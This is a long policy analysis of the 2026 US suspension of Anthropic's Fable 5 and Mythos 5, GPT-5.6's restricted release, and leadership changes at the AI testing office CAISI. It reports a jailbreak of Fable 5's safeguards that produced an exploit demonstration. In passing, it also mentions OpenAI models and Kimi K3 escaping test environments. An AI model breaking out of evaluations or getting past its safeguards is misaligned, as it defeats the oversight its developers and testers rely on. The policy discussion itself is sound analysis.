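Anthropic had told the government about Fable's launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic itself claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us*.

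On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

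People still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration. It gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. David Sacks, the former AI czar, thought the technique could help someone get a cyberweapon working. Rozenshtein (2026) set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* three days after the shutdown and called the facts murky.

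Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to several of them in three phone calls and argued that the technique did not remove the model's safeguards in general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

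In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The government had never used export controls this way. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm doubted that the department could treat remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. The House had also passed a bill in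 January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible, at least compared with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick signed the letter, but the decision may not have been mainly his. PBS NewsHour reported that the president shared Jassy's concern. Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It also cited a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the discussions. The list included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls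 at the Commerce Department, the White House staff secretary and a presidential policy assistant. It did not include CAISI's director, Chris Fall.

The Commerce Department was therefore well represented, but by its secretary and export control officials, who, unlike CAISI, had the power to act within hours.

### What CAISI had tested

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, according to Transformer. The blog post *Anthropic Response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspension* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's complaint of 12 June that it had spent thousands of hours before launch working with UK AISI, private firms and "the US government" to try to break the models' safeguards. Anthropic did not name the US agency, but CAISI was the obvious candidate because it had a standing agreement to do this work.

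If so, CAISI's staff probably knew as much about Fable 5's safeguards as anyone in the government when Jassy called. They could have tried to reproduce Amazon's result and checked whether weaker models could do the same, which was the main point in dispute. Neither of Axios' two accounts of the shutdown mentions the agency. Somebody may have contacted CAISI without reporters learning of it, but a 90-minute afternoon deadline left little time for tests.

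Some of the administration's worries were also outside CAISI's expertise. Testing a model's safeguards, for example, would not reveal much about the model's customers. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that the company had given a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organization was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic withdrew the telecom's access without needing a threat.

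CAISI's documented involvement came after the weekend, when Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on Monday 15 June, according to Transformer. Fall was probably at a meeting that officials told Axios the Commerce Department would hold that day with three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini. Anthropic also planned to meet the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

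Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and CyberScoop expected Fable 5 to become even harder to use for defensive security.

Anthropic then announced that CAISI's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong." This is the best public evidence of what CAISI thought, but it comes from the company whose product CAISI was testing. CAISI published no report of its own, and the administration had stopped it from publishing such assessments that month. Anthropic may well have left out criticisms, but it is unlikely to have invented the finding, because it was still negotiating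 with the Commerce Department over wider access to Mythos 5 and the department could easily have contradicted it.

If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the word "prior" means that CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that the government had considered too weak to leave in place. Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached this view. Officials may have ignored the view on 12 June, or CAISI may have formed it only afterward, when it tested the old safeguards for comparison with the new ones. CAISI could also have praised the safeguards and still accepted that Amazon had found a gap. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

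### How the models came back

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

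CAISI's tests probably helped get the restrictions lifted. The government had objected to a hole in the safeguards, and someone had to check Anthropic's claim that it had fixed the problem. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISI was the part of the department best able to do the analysis.

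But Lutnick formally based the withdrawal on an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. Bessent and Wiles also pushed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, Transformer reported. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept arguing for terms friendlier to industry. A poor result from CAISI might have delayed the return of the models, but it seems less likely that a good result would have brought them back if Bessent and Wiles had opposed it.

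### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. But the company did not expect the restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to begin the release with a small group of government-approved partners. A source said they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

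Altman also spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. CAISI was presumably one of these parts, but the request had come from the White House.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company publicly said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default," since it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI still expected a broad release within weeks and said the government supported that plan as long as further testing raised no concerns.

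A source told Axios that CAISI did the further testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July the same source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light," and the model went on general release two days later.

This is the clearest case of CAISI's work coming before a decision, although nobody has published what it found or whether it made a recommendation. The tests could plausibly have affected the decision, since finding a serious problem would have given the White House grounds to extend the delay. CAISI had no similar chance to influence the decision in Anthropic's case, where officials ordered the shutdown within a day of Amazon's warning.

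A White House official denied that there had been any green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies decide for themselves when and how to release their models. This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's remark about approving Fable 5, made about a week earlier. The official may have described the law accurately, because nobody has identified a statute that would have let the government keep GPT-5.6 from American customers. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, as Fortune noted, but it also knew that the government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks before.

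### The June executive order

The official was relying on an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Sacks and other technology figures had reportedly called him before he postponed it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

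Trump's main instruction in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) was to set up a voluntary system for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for measuring a model's cyber abilities, choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," and design a process through which developers could give the government access to such models.

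Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners," which the government and developer choose together. These partners get early access so that they can repair their own systems. News reports often described this as a 30-day review before release, but the total wait before a public release could be longer than 30 days, or much shorter, since 30 is a maximum and no developer has to take part. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

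The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, lead the work on testing. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. CAISI is one level below the NIST director. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered after consulting fewer officials, none of them from the Commerce Department.

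There are sensible reasons for this. The tests are classified, the NSA knows more about hacking than any other American agency, and Bessent had been worried about the banks since April. The order also covers only cyber abilities, which are part of what CAISI tests. Still, Trump could have named the office that had spent two years testing American companies' models, but he gave it a role only through NIST, if at all. The lead agencies must coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could still ask CAISI to do much of the testing.

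### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models had begun to find flaws faster than people could fix them, and several organizations might scan the same program and find the same flaw. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, check that reported flaws were real, decide which were most urgent and help distribute fixes. In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was running under the name Gold Eagle.

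CNBC pointed out that CAISI was missing from the announcement, and some coverage of Fall's resignation later cited the omission as a sign of the agency's decline. 张, who relayed the remark in Chinese, wrongly wrote that the Commerce Department was among the agencies included. The White House listed the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Pentagon. It quoted Bessent, Hegseth, Cairncross and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

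CAISI's omission from the July announcement is weak evidence of its standing. The announcement reflected a decision Trump had made in June, when he assigned the clearinghouse to the Treasury, to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Gold Eagle also does different work from CAISI. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, such as the programs that banks and power companies use, and CISA has long handled those flaws. The part of the order on model testing is much better evidence of CAISI's standing.

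### Had the administration sidelined CAISI?

Transformer argued that CAISI was not in danger of closing, but had been only "peripherally involved" in the export controls and in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. The evidence from the Anthropic case supports this. Fall's staff had tested the model and he received a briefing on its abilities, but other people decided what to do about it. He appears in the accounts mainly after the technical repairs began.

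Transformer's description fits GPT-5.6 less well. CAISI was peripheral to the White House's request for a limited release, but it tested the model before the wide release.

Transformer also compared CAISI with its British counterpart, UK AISI. In the documents they published about these models, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This could mean that CAISI found less, or only that its findings were kept confidential. Anthropic did cite CAISI once it had praise to report. The comparison is better evidence of CAISI's public standing than of the quality of its tests.

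Others expected CAISI to become more important. Transformer noted reports that the agency would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was drafting. OpenAI proposed that a stronger CAISI become the government's leading evaluator of frontier models and measure how far AI systems could improve themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal was part of a package that would also have overridden state AI laws. A company might well prefer one federal tester it already knows to many state regulators.

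After getting its models back, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, computing power and help from its technical staff. It named CAISI among the offices it had worked with, but made the promise to "designated government partners," which could equally mean the NSA.

The two views are compatible, because an agency can do most of the testing and still have very little influence over the decisions that follow. "Sidelined" is slightly misleading because it suggests that CAISI used to take part in such decisions. Axios described the request to OpenAI as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, so there were no earlier decisions for CAISI to take part in. The government did not give CAISI a role when it began making these decisions in June.

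### A licensing system without published rules

People with quite different politics said that the government had begun to license AI models without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary system of approval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, made a similar case in August. It accepted that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that after the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market, any company that received a request would understand what might happen if it refused.

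This argument is strongest for Anthropic, which faced an actual license requirement, even if on paper it applied only to foreigners. OpenAI's case is less clear. It had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the shutdown, so fear cannot fully explain its cooperation. But it objected publicly and complied anyway, and the government approved each of its first customers. A company that wanted to release a similar model that summer could not safely have assumed that it could ignore the White House.

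The administration completed its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the National Cyber Director's office explained the framework to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Coleman, 2026).

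The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the August article, published *The Many Open Questions* in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered, who could see the rules and whether the rules stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for UK AISI, which depends on such sharing for its early tests of American models.

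The secrecy also makes CAISI's position hard to judge. A company could get a good result from CAISI, as Anthropic apparently did, without knowing whether it would affect the restrictions on its models. In an ordinary licensing system, an applicant knows which tests it has to pass and who marks them. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. Under the order, the director of the NSA sets that level.

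## Why did Fall resign?

Neither Fall nor the Commerce Department has publicly explained why he resigned. An unnamed department official told Axios that the job had always been temporary. Some observers linked his departure to CAISI's lack of influence, and a Democratic congressman wrote that the White House had forced him out. The official's account has the most support, although it does not explain why Fall left before the department had a successor ready.

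### The announcement

The Daily Signal and Axios broke the news on Monday 20 July, and both presented it as a scoop. In The Daily Signal, Mitchell, who had reported Fall's selection in April, cited two sources familiar with the matter. Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed the resignation to Axios. A second spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, sent Axios a one-sentence statement that NIST director Arvind Raman would "continue to oversee CAISI" and also become its acting director. The department gave other reporters the same sentence.

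The department said little else on the record. Its spokespeople did not give a reason, a last day of work or the name of a permanent successor. They told Johnson that the department was filling the position, but gave no details of the circumstances. The White House declined to comment to Reuters.

Fall does not seem to have spoken to reporters. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says Axios reported that Fall had confirmed the resignation, but Axios attributed the confirmation to the department.

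The exact date Fall left is unclear. Mitchell wrote that he "has resigned," Axios wrote that he "is resigning," and Eichamer's statement covered what would happen after he left. He may have stayed for a few more days. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) dates Raman's appointment as acting director to July, so the handover came before the end of the month.

The word "resigned" is also little evidence of why Fall left. He could have resigned because he wanted to go, because an agreed period had ended, or because a superior wanted him out. Burns left in April because someone asked him to resign, according to the Washington Post.

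### Reactions

Most of the coverage treated the resignation as a sign of disorder in the administration's AI policy. Fall ran an office inside NIST, and the White House had lacked a clear point person on AI since David Sacks stepped down as AI czar in March. CNBC therefore overstated Fall's role when it wrote, according to PYMNTS, that his resignation left the White House without such a person.

Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but that count seems to include Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025, more than seventeen months before Fall. MeriTalk more accurately counted two leadership changes in three months, which is arguably worse turnover.

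Several reporters also noted that the office lost its director at a bad time. On the Friday before the announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at some programming tasks. The release revived an argument in the administration about whether to restrict Chinese models. The Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license to use their software. MeriTalk reported that officials were also weighing sanctions over claims that Chinese firms had distilled American models. CAISI tests Chinese models, so its findings could have been useful in both discussions.

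No report describes Fall's position on this argument, though the timing might suggest that he left over it. The release of Kimi K3 probably did not cause his departure, because the department had apparently been looking for a new director for several weeks by then.

The biggest AI story of the week, even for specialists, was the alarm in Washington over the Chinese model, not the resignation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* listed the resignation after two other items. OpenAI models had broken out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also introduced a bill to let the government suspend AI development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

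Representative Ro Khanna reacted more strongly three weeks later, in a 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna called the delay in finding a permanent director "dangerous" because of recent advances in American and Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

### A temporary appointment

The Commerce official who spoke to Axios said that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace him. Axios also reported that the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks."

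The Hill also reported that the job was always meant to be temporary, according to PYMNTS. This may not be independent confirmation, since PYMNTS does not identify The Hill's source, who could have been the same official.

The claim is plausible. The department needed a director within days of deciding against Burns, and Fall was readily available if, as Bennet reports, he was already advising the deputy commerce secretary. He had also run ARPA-E while it had no director. If the department wanted an experienced manager to run CAISI while it searched properly, he was an obvious choice.

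But the department did not mention a time limit in its April statements to Mitchell and MeriTalk. It also did not call Fall acting director, a title it gave Raman in July.

The department could have had a good reason not to disclose a time limit. It had just lost one director in embarrassing circumstances, and CAISI was about to announce agreements with three large companies. Those companies might have taken Fall less seriously if they had known he would leave by the summer. The fact that the department didn't mention a limit in April therefore counts against the official's claim, but does not disprove it.

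The timing of his departure is harder to explain. A temporary director would normally stay until the permanent one arrives, and the department had nobody ready on 20 July. It gave the job to Raman, who had taken over NIST less than three weeks earlier. Raman was still running both organizations in early September, according to ANSI. Perhaps Fall had agreed to serve for about three months and the search ran late, but the official did not mention an agreed term. Or Fall may have intended to stay longer and changed his mind.

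The official's remark about candidates is more useful than the claim about a temporary job. Raman, whom the Senate confirmed on 18 May, took office on 30 June, so a search lasting "several weeks" would cover almost all of Raman's time at NIST or would have begun before it. If the official was right, people in the department expected to replace Fall well before the public heard about it, and the departure that Axios called abrupt may have surprised them much less than it surprised outsiders.

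However, an early search does not show why he was leaving. The department would have looked for candidates if it had hired Fall for a few months, if he had told his superiors in June that he wanted to go, or if they had decided to replace him.

The department also had a reason to present the departure as planned, because a temporary director leaving on schedule is less embarrassing than a second failed appointment in three months. In April it had played down Burns's exit by saying he was still being onboarded. Neither Kass nor Eichamer is on record as saying in July that Fall's job was temporary, although this would have explained why he left. The claim came from an official whom Axios did not name.

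### Frustration with CAISI's position

Fall also had reasons to be unhappy. Officials outside CAISI had made the main decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, with little apparent input from CAISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, about six weeks before he resigned, that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed President Trump's new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

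No available report quotes Fall, a colleague or an unnamed official as saying that he left because CAISI's findings neither reached the public nor had much effect on policy. That would be an understandable reason for a research manager to leave, but others have only inferred it from the order of events.

Some of the coverage encouraged this inference. CNBC's report on the resignation mentioned that the White House had left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. After giving the news, Mitchell recalled the export controls on Anthropic's models and CAISI's reported praise for their safeguards. These details are relevant to CAISI's standing, but neither CNBC nor Mitchell presented them as the cause of the resignation.

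On 4 August, the AI newsletter Roko's Basilisk used Fall's departure in a discussion of whether people responsible for AI safety also have the authority they need. But it noted that neither Fall nor the department had explained the resignation, so it had no direct evidence of his motive.

Several days before Fall resigned, Transformer described CAISI as sidelined. The article therefore cannot show why he left, but it does show that people already thought CAISI had too little influence.

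CAISI's prospects were also somewhat better in July than in June. It had tested GPT-5.6 before the model's general release, and there were reports that it would have an important role in new voluntary standards. Johnson wrote that the White House had "elevated" CAISI's work as a way to judge which models had made a major advance in cyber or other abilities. The pause on public reports was supposed to last only while officials implemented the executive order. If Fall wanted influence, he had some reason to wait.

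Fall may have decided to resign before things improved. A decision in mid-June would fit the official's account of the search, because the department could then have started looking for candidates around the time Raman arrived. Axios reported that Lutnick's standing in the White House rose in the same weeks, after he imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington at the time. He may well have noticed which of the two the White House valued more, but there is no evidence of what he thought.

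### Khanna's claim that the White House ousted Fall

Khanna's letter describes the departure in two ways. On the first page, Khanna wrote that Fall "resigned only three months after assuming his role," citing Axios. In his first question to Lutnick, he wrote that public reporting indicated that the White House had "abruptly ousted both Collin Burns and Chris Falls [sic]." He then asked the department to justify the reported ousters, the deletion of a web page about CAISI's testing agreements, and the block on CAISI's reports.

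One footnote supports all three claims. It cites the source in the previous note ("Ibid."), then Transformer and the Wall Street Journal.

Transformer's article supports much of the question. It reported that the White House had removed Burns, that the department had taken down the page and that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. But the article appeared before Fall resigned, and it calls him CAISI's lead. The Journal's article is even older. Senator Budd's office published a letter on 26 June that already cited reports of the publishing ban. Both articles came before the resignation, so neither could have reported that the White House forced Fall out in July.

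That leaves "Ibid.," which refers to a Wired story about Kimi K3 escaping from a test environment. The incident happened in August, so the story could have mentioned Fall's departure, although it would be a strange source for a claim about why he left. The reference may be a mistake, since "Ibid." can end up pointing to the wrong source when somebody adds or moves a footnote. Khanna's office may have meant one of the articles cited on the first page, which include the Post's April story about Burns and Axios' report that Fall had resigned.

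The simplest explanation is that somebody in Khanna's office combined the two departures in one sentence and used a verb that was accurate only for the first. Khanna could instead have heard something privately, but the letter cites public reporting for the claim.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea that Fall's superiors wanted him out. The administration had already removed one director that spring, and a search that began before Fall resigned would be consistent with a decision to replace him too. Raman, as the new head of NIST, might have wanted to choose CAISI's director.

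In April, though, the Post reported the White House's role in Burns's removal within about a day of the news that the department had replaced him. No similar report about Fall seems to have appeared in the weeks after 20 July, even though reporters had good reason to look for one. Fall's background also gave the White House no obvious reason to object to him, unlike Burns's. Fall may still have been quietly asked to resign, but the case for that is much weaker than the case that the White House removed Burns.

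### Fall's next job

On 13 October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), a large think tank in Washington, announced that Fall had joined its Economic Security and Technology Department as a vice president. The department includes the Wadhwani AI Center and programs on strategic technologies, energy and American innovation. The job suits Fall, who had managed energy research and then an AI testing office.

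CSIS made the announcement twelve weeks after the resignation. Think tanks can take months to fill senior posts, so Fall could have been discussing the job while still at CAISI, but he could equally have started looking in August. There is no public evidence that he left government because he had an offer from CSIS.

The move makes it less likely that Fall resigned to join an AI company, although such companies had obvious reasons to want a former CAISI director. If that was his plan, he had apparently changed it by October. He stayed close to AI policy, so he had probably not lost interest in it.

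At CSIS, Fall no longer needs the Commerce Department's approval to talk about the episode, although he must still protect confidential information. He does not appear to have explained his departure since joining. This is weak evidence against a serious quarrel. People who leave on good terms often say nothing, but so do people who hope to work in government again.

The official's account is the best available explanation, mainly because it is the only one from somebody in a position to know. It would be more convincing if the official had said how long Fall had agreed to serve. Frustration could have made him leave sooner than planned, so both explanations could be true. The date he first told the department he was leaving would help distinguish between them, but neither he nor the department has made it public.

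## Who is Arvind Raman, and what does an acting director change?

Arvind Raman is a mechanical engineer who became director of NIST on 30 June 2026, three weeks before the Commerce Department also made him acting director of CAISI. He was already Fall's superior, so the change removed a layer of management and brought in nobody new. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It does not seem to have named one by early December, and Raman has now run the office for longer than Fall did.

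### From Purdue to NIST

Raman studied engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and came to the United States in about 1991 for a master's degree at Purdue University in Indiana. In *Statement of Arvind Raman* (2026), his opening remarks to the Senate Commerce Committee, he recalled arriving with a few hundred dollars and getting by on a university loan. After earning a doctorate at Berkeley, he returned to Purdue in 2000 to teach and became its dean of engineering in 2023.

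According to NIST (2026), Raman's research covers atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. An atomic force microscope moves a tiny tip on a flexible arm across a surface and records how the arm bends, which reveals features far too small for an ordinary microscope. Its users have to work out whether an odd reading comes from the surface or the instrument, and CAISI's testers have a similar problem when a model gets a strange score. But NIST's biography mentions no work on AI models, so Raman, like Fall, has to rely on the staff to judge an evaluation.

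He did know NIST. He spent a month doing research there early in his career and often worked with its nanotechnology researchers afterward.

At Purdue, Raman led LASER PULSE, a consortium funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). In February 2025, President Trump cited a $70 million development research center at Purdue, apparently the same project, as an example of wasteful spending. The administration later ended it, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Trump still nominated Raman to run NIST in October 2025.

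In February 2026 Raman sent the Senate a 35-page résumé and replaced it a day later with a 30-page one that left out work on diversity programs and some of his work for USAID. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether anyone had told him to make the cuts, and he answered no, according to the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026).

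MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Raman to Lead NIST* reported that the committee approved Raman by 16 votes to 12, largely along party lines. The full Senate confirmed him on 18 May in a single resolution with nearly 50 other nominees. The NIST post was his first job in the federal government.

### His views on AI testing

At the hearing on 5 March, Raman talked more about standards than about testing. He told senators it was "vitally important" that America lead in setting technical standards, and said he would "proudly play" the role of bringing industry and government together on a common AI standard, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026). He declined to comment on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

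Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, thought NIST had strayed from objective science under Biden when it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. He asked Raman to commit to an "apolitical mission" and to keep NIST from promoting left-wing ideology "under the guise of 'safety'." Raman agreed, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*.

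In his written answers after the hearing, he said that CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory should focus on testing models and on AI metrology, the science of measuring what AI systems do. He also supported evaluating both American and rival countries' systems, as the AI Action Plan recommends.

Most of this was safe for a nominee to say. When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked how he would build a framework that defines the conditions under which an AI system performs reliably, Raman listed NIST's existing priorities and did not describe a framework.

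In one answer, Raman wrote that NIST's AI work would give "stakeholders in government and the broader public" critical information on how well AI systems perform. Then in June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports, and the pause was still in effect when Raman took office. He does not seem to have said publicly whether he agrees with it.

### What an acting director can do

Before 20 July, Fall reported to Raman, who reported to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Raman now does Fall's job as well as his own. The department has not said who handles the day-to-day work of scheduling tests, answering the companies' questions and settling arguments about results, but it is presumably CAISI's senior staff.

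The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the main federal law on temporary officials, probably does not apply to Raman. It covers posts that require a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. It restricts who can fill such a post temporarily and generally limits the arrangement to 210 days, with more time while the Senate considers a nominee. The NIST directorship is such a post, but the Commerce Department fills the CAISI directorship without the Senate. The department can therefore apparently leave Raman in place for as long as it likes. If the 210-day limit did apply, it would run out in mid-February 2027.

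CAISI also had no law of its own that might have set rules for succession. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize the center, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*.

Raman can therefore do almost everything a permanent director could. He can sign a testing agreement, approve a guideline, hire staff and speak for the office. As NIST director, he would have had authority over most of this even without the second title. The main difference is that other people know his decisions may last only until a successor arrives. A company negotiating how early it will hand over its models might prefer to wait for the permanent director, and so might a researcher deciding whether to take a job.

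Raman does not have full control of the office, but this has little to do with his being acting director. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Fall would have had to work with them too, and a permanent successor would have to agree with the White House on who directs the staff.

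### The rest of Raman's job

NIST has about 3,400 people and a budget of $1.85 billion for 2026. CAISI's share is $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, and about $15 million according to Transformer. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, implies about $11 million. All three figures are less than 1 percent of NIST's budget, which would amount to less than half an hour of a forty-hour week if Raman divided it in proportion to the budget.

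He surely gives it more than that, but he has many other demands on his time. NIST runs semiconductor programs under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. In 2025 the Commerce Department canceled a $7.4 billion arrangement with Natcast, the nonprofit that ran a national semiconductor research center, and NIST took over the center. Senators from both parties have also questioned NIST about money it withheld from centers that help small manufacturers. In March, 14 states and territories were waiting for NIST to approve their plans under a $42 billion broadband program.

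NIST's scientists also keep the official time, develop encryption standards and work on quantum technology. More than 60 percent of the institute's buildings fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition in 2023, according to a National Academies study that Senator John Hickenlooper cited. Hickenlooper and others had heard that NIST was restricting foreign researchers, who number up to 500.

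NIST also works on AI outside CAISI. In August, it joined the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI, through NIST's centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget to $854 million in 2027, less than half of the 2026 figure. About two-thirds of the cut comes from dropping one-time projects that Congress had added, but NIST would still lose a great deal, including its whole program for small manufacturers. The same request would increase CAISI's budget to $27 million. Raman has a good reason to pay attention to CAISI, since it is one of the few parts of NIST that the administration wants to expand, but the cuts elsewhere may take up much of his time.

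### Is the arrangement good for CAISI?

The best argument for having the head of NIST also run CAISI, for now, is access to the commerce secretary. A CAISI director who wants the secretary to act on a finding has to go through the head of NIST. This matters more since the June executive order, under which the agencies leading the work on testing consult the secretary through the director of NIST. CAISI's findings can now reach those consultations through one fewer person.

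Senators also questioned Raman about CAISI before they confirmed him, and they can remind him of his answers. The staff had already had two new directors in April, and with Raman they did not have to get used to another stranger.

Testing also seems to have continued. In July CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. The center has also kept writing guidance under Raman. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift," the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

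In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna cited the Kimi K3 assessment as a reason CAISI needed a permanent director, and asked how the department would measure the risks of advanced Chinese open-weight models without one. But CAISI produced that assessment within two weeks of the model's release, around the time the director changed, so its staff can evidently measure a model without a full-time head.

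Khanna's worry is more convincing about what happens after a test, when somebody has to press CAISI's results on officials and companies. A full-time director can spend all week doing this. Raman has a higher rank and may get a quicker hearing, but he also has to discuss chip subsidies and broadband plans with the same secretary.

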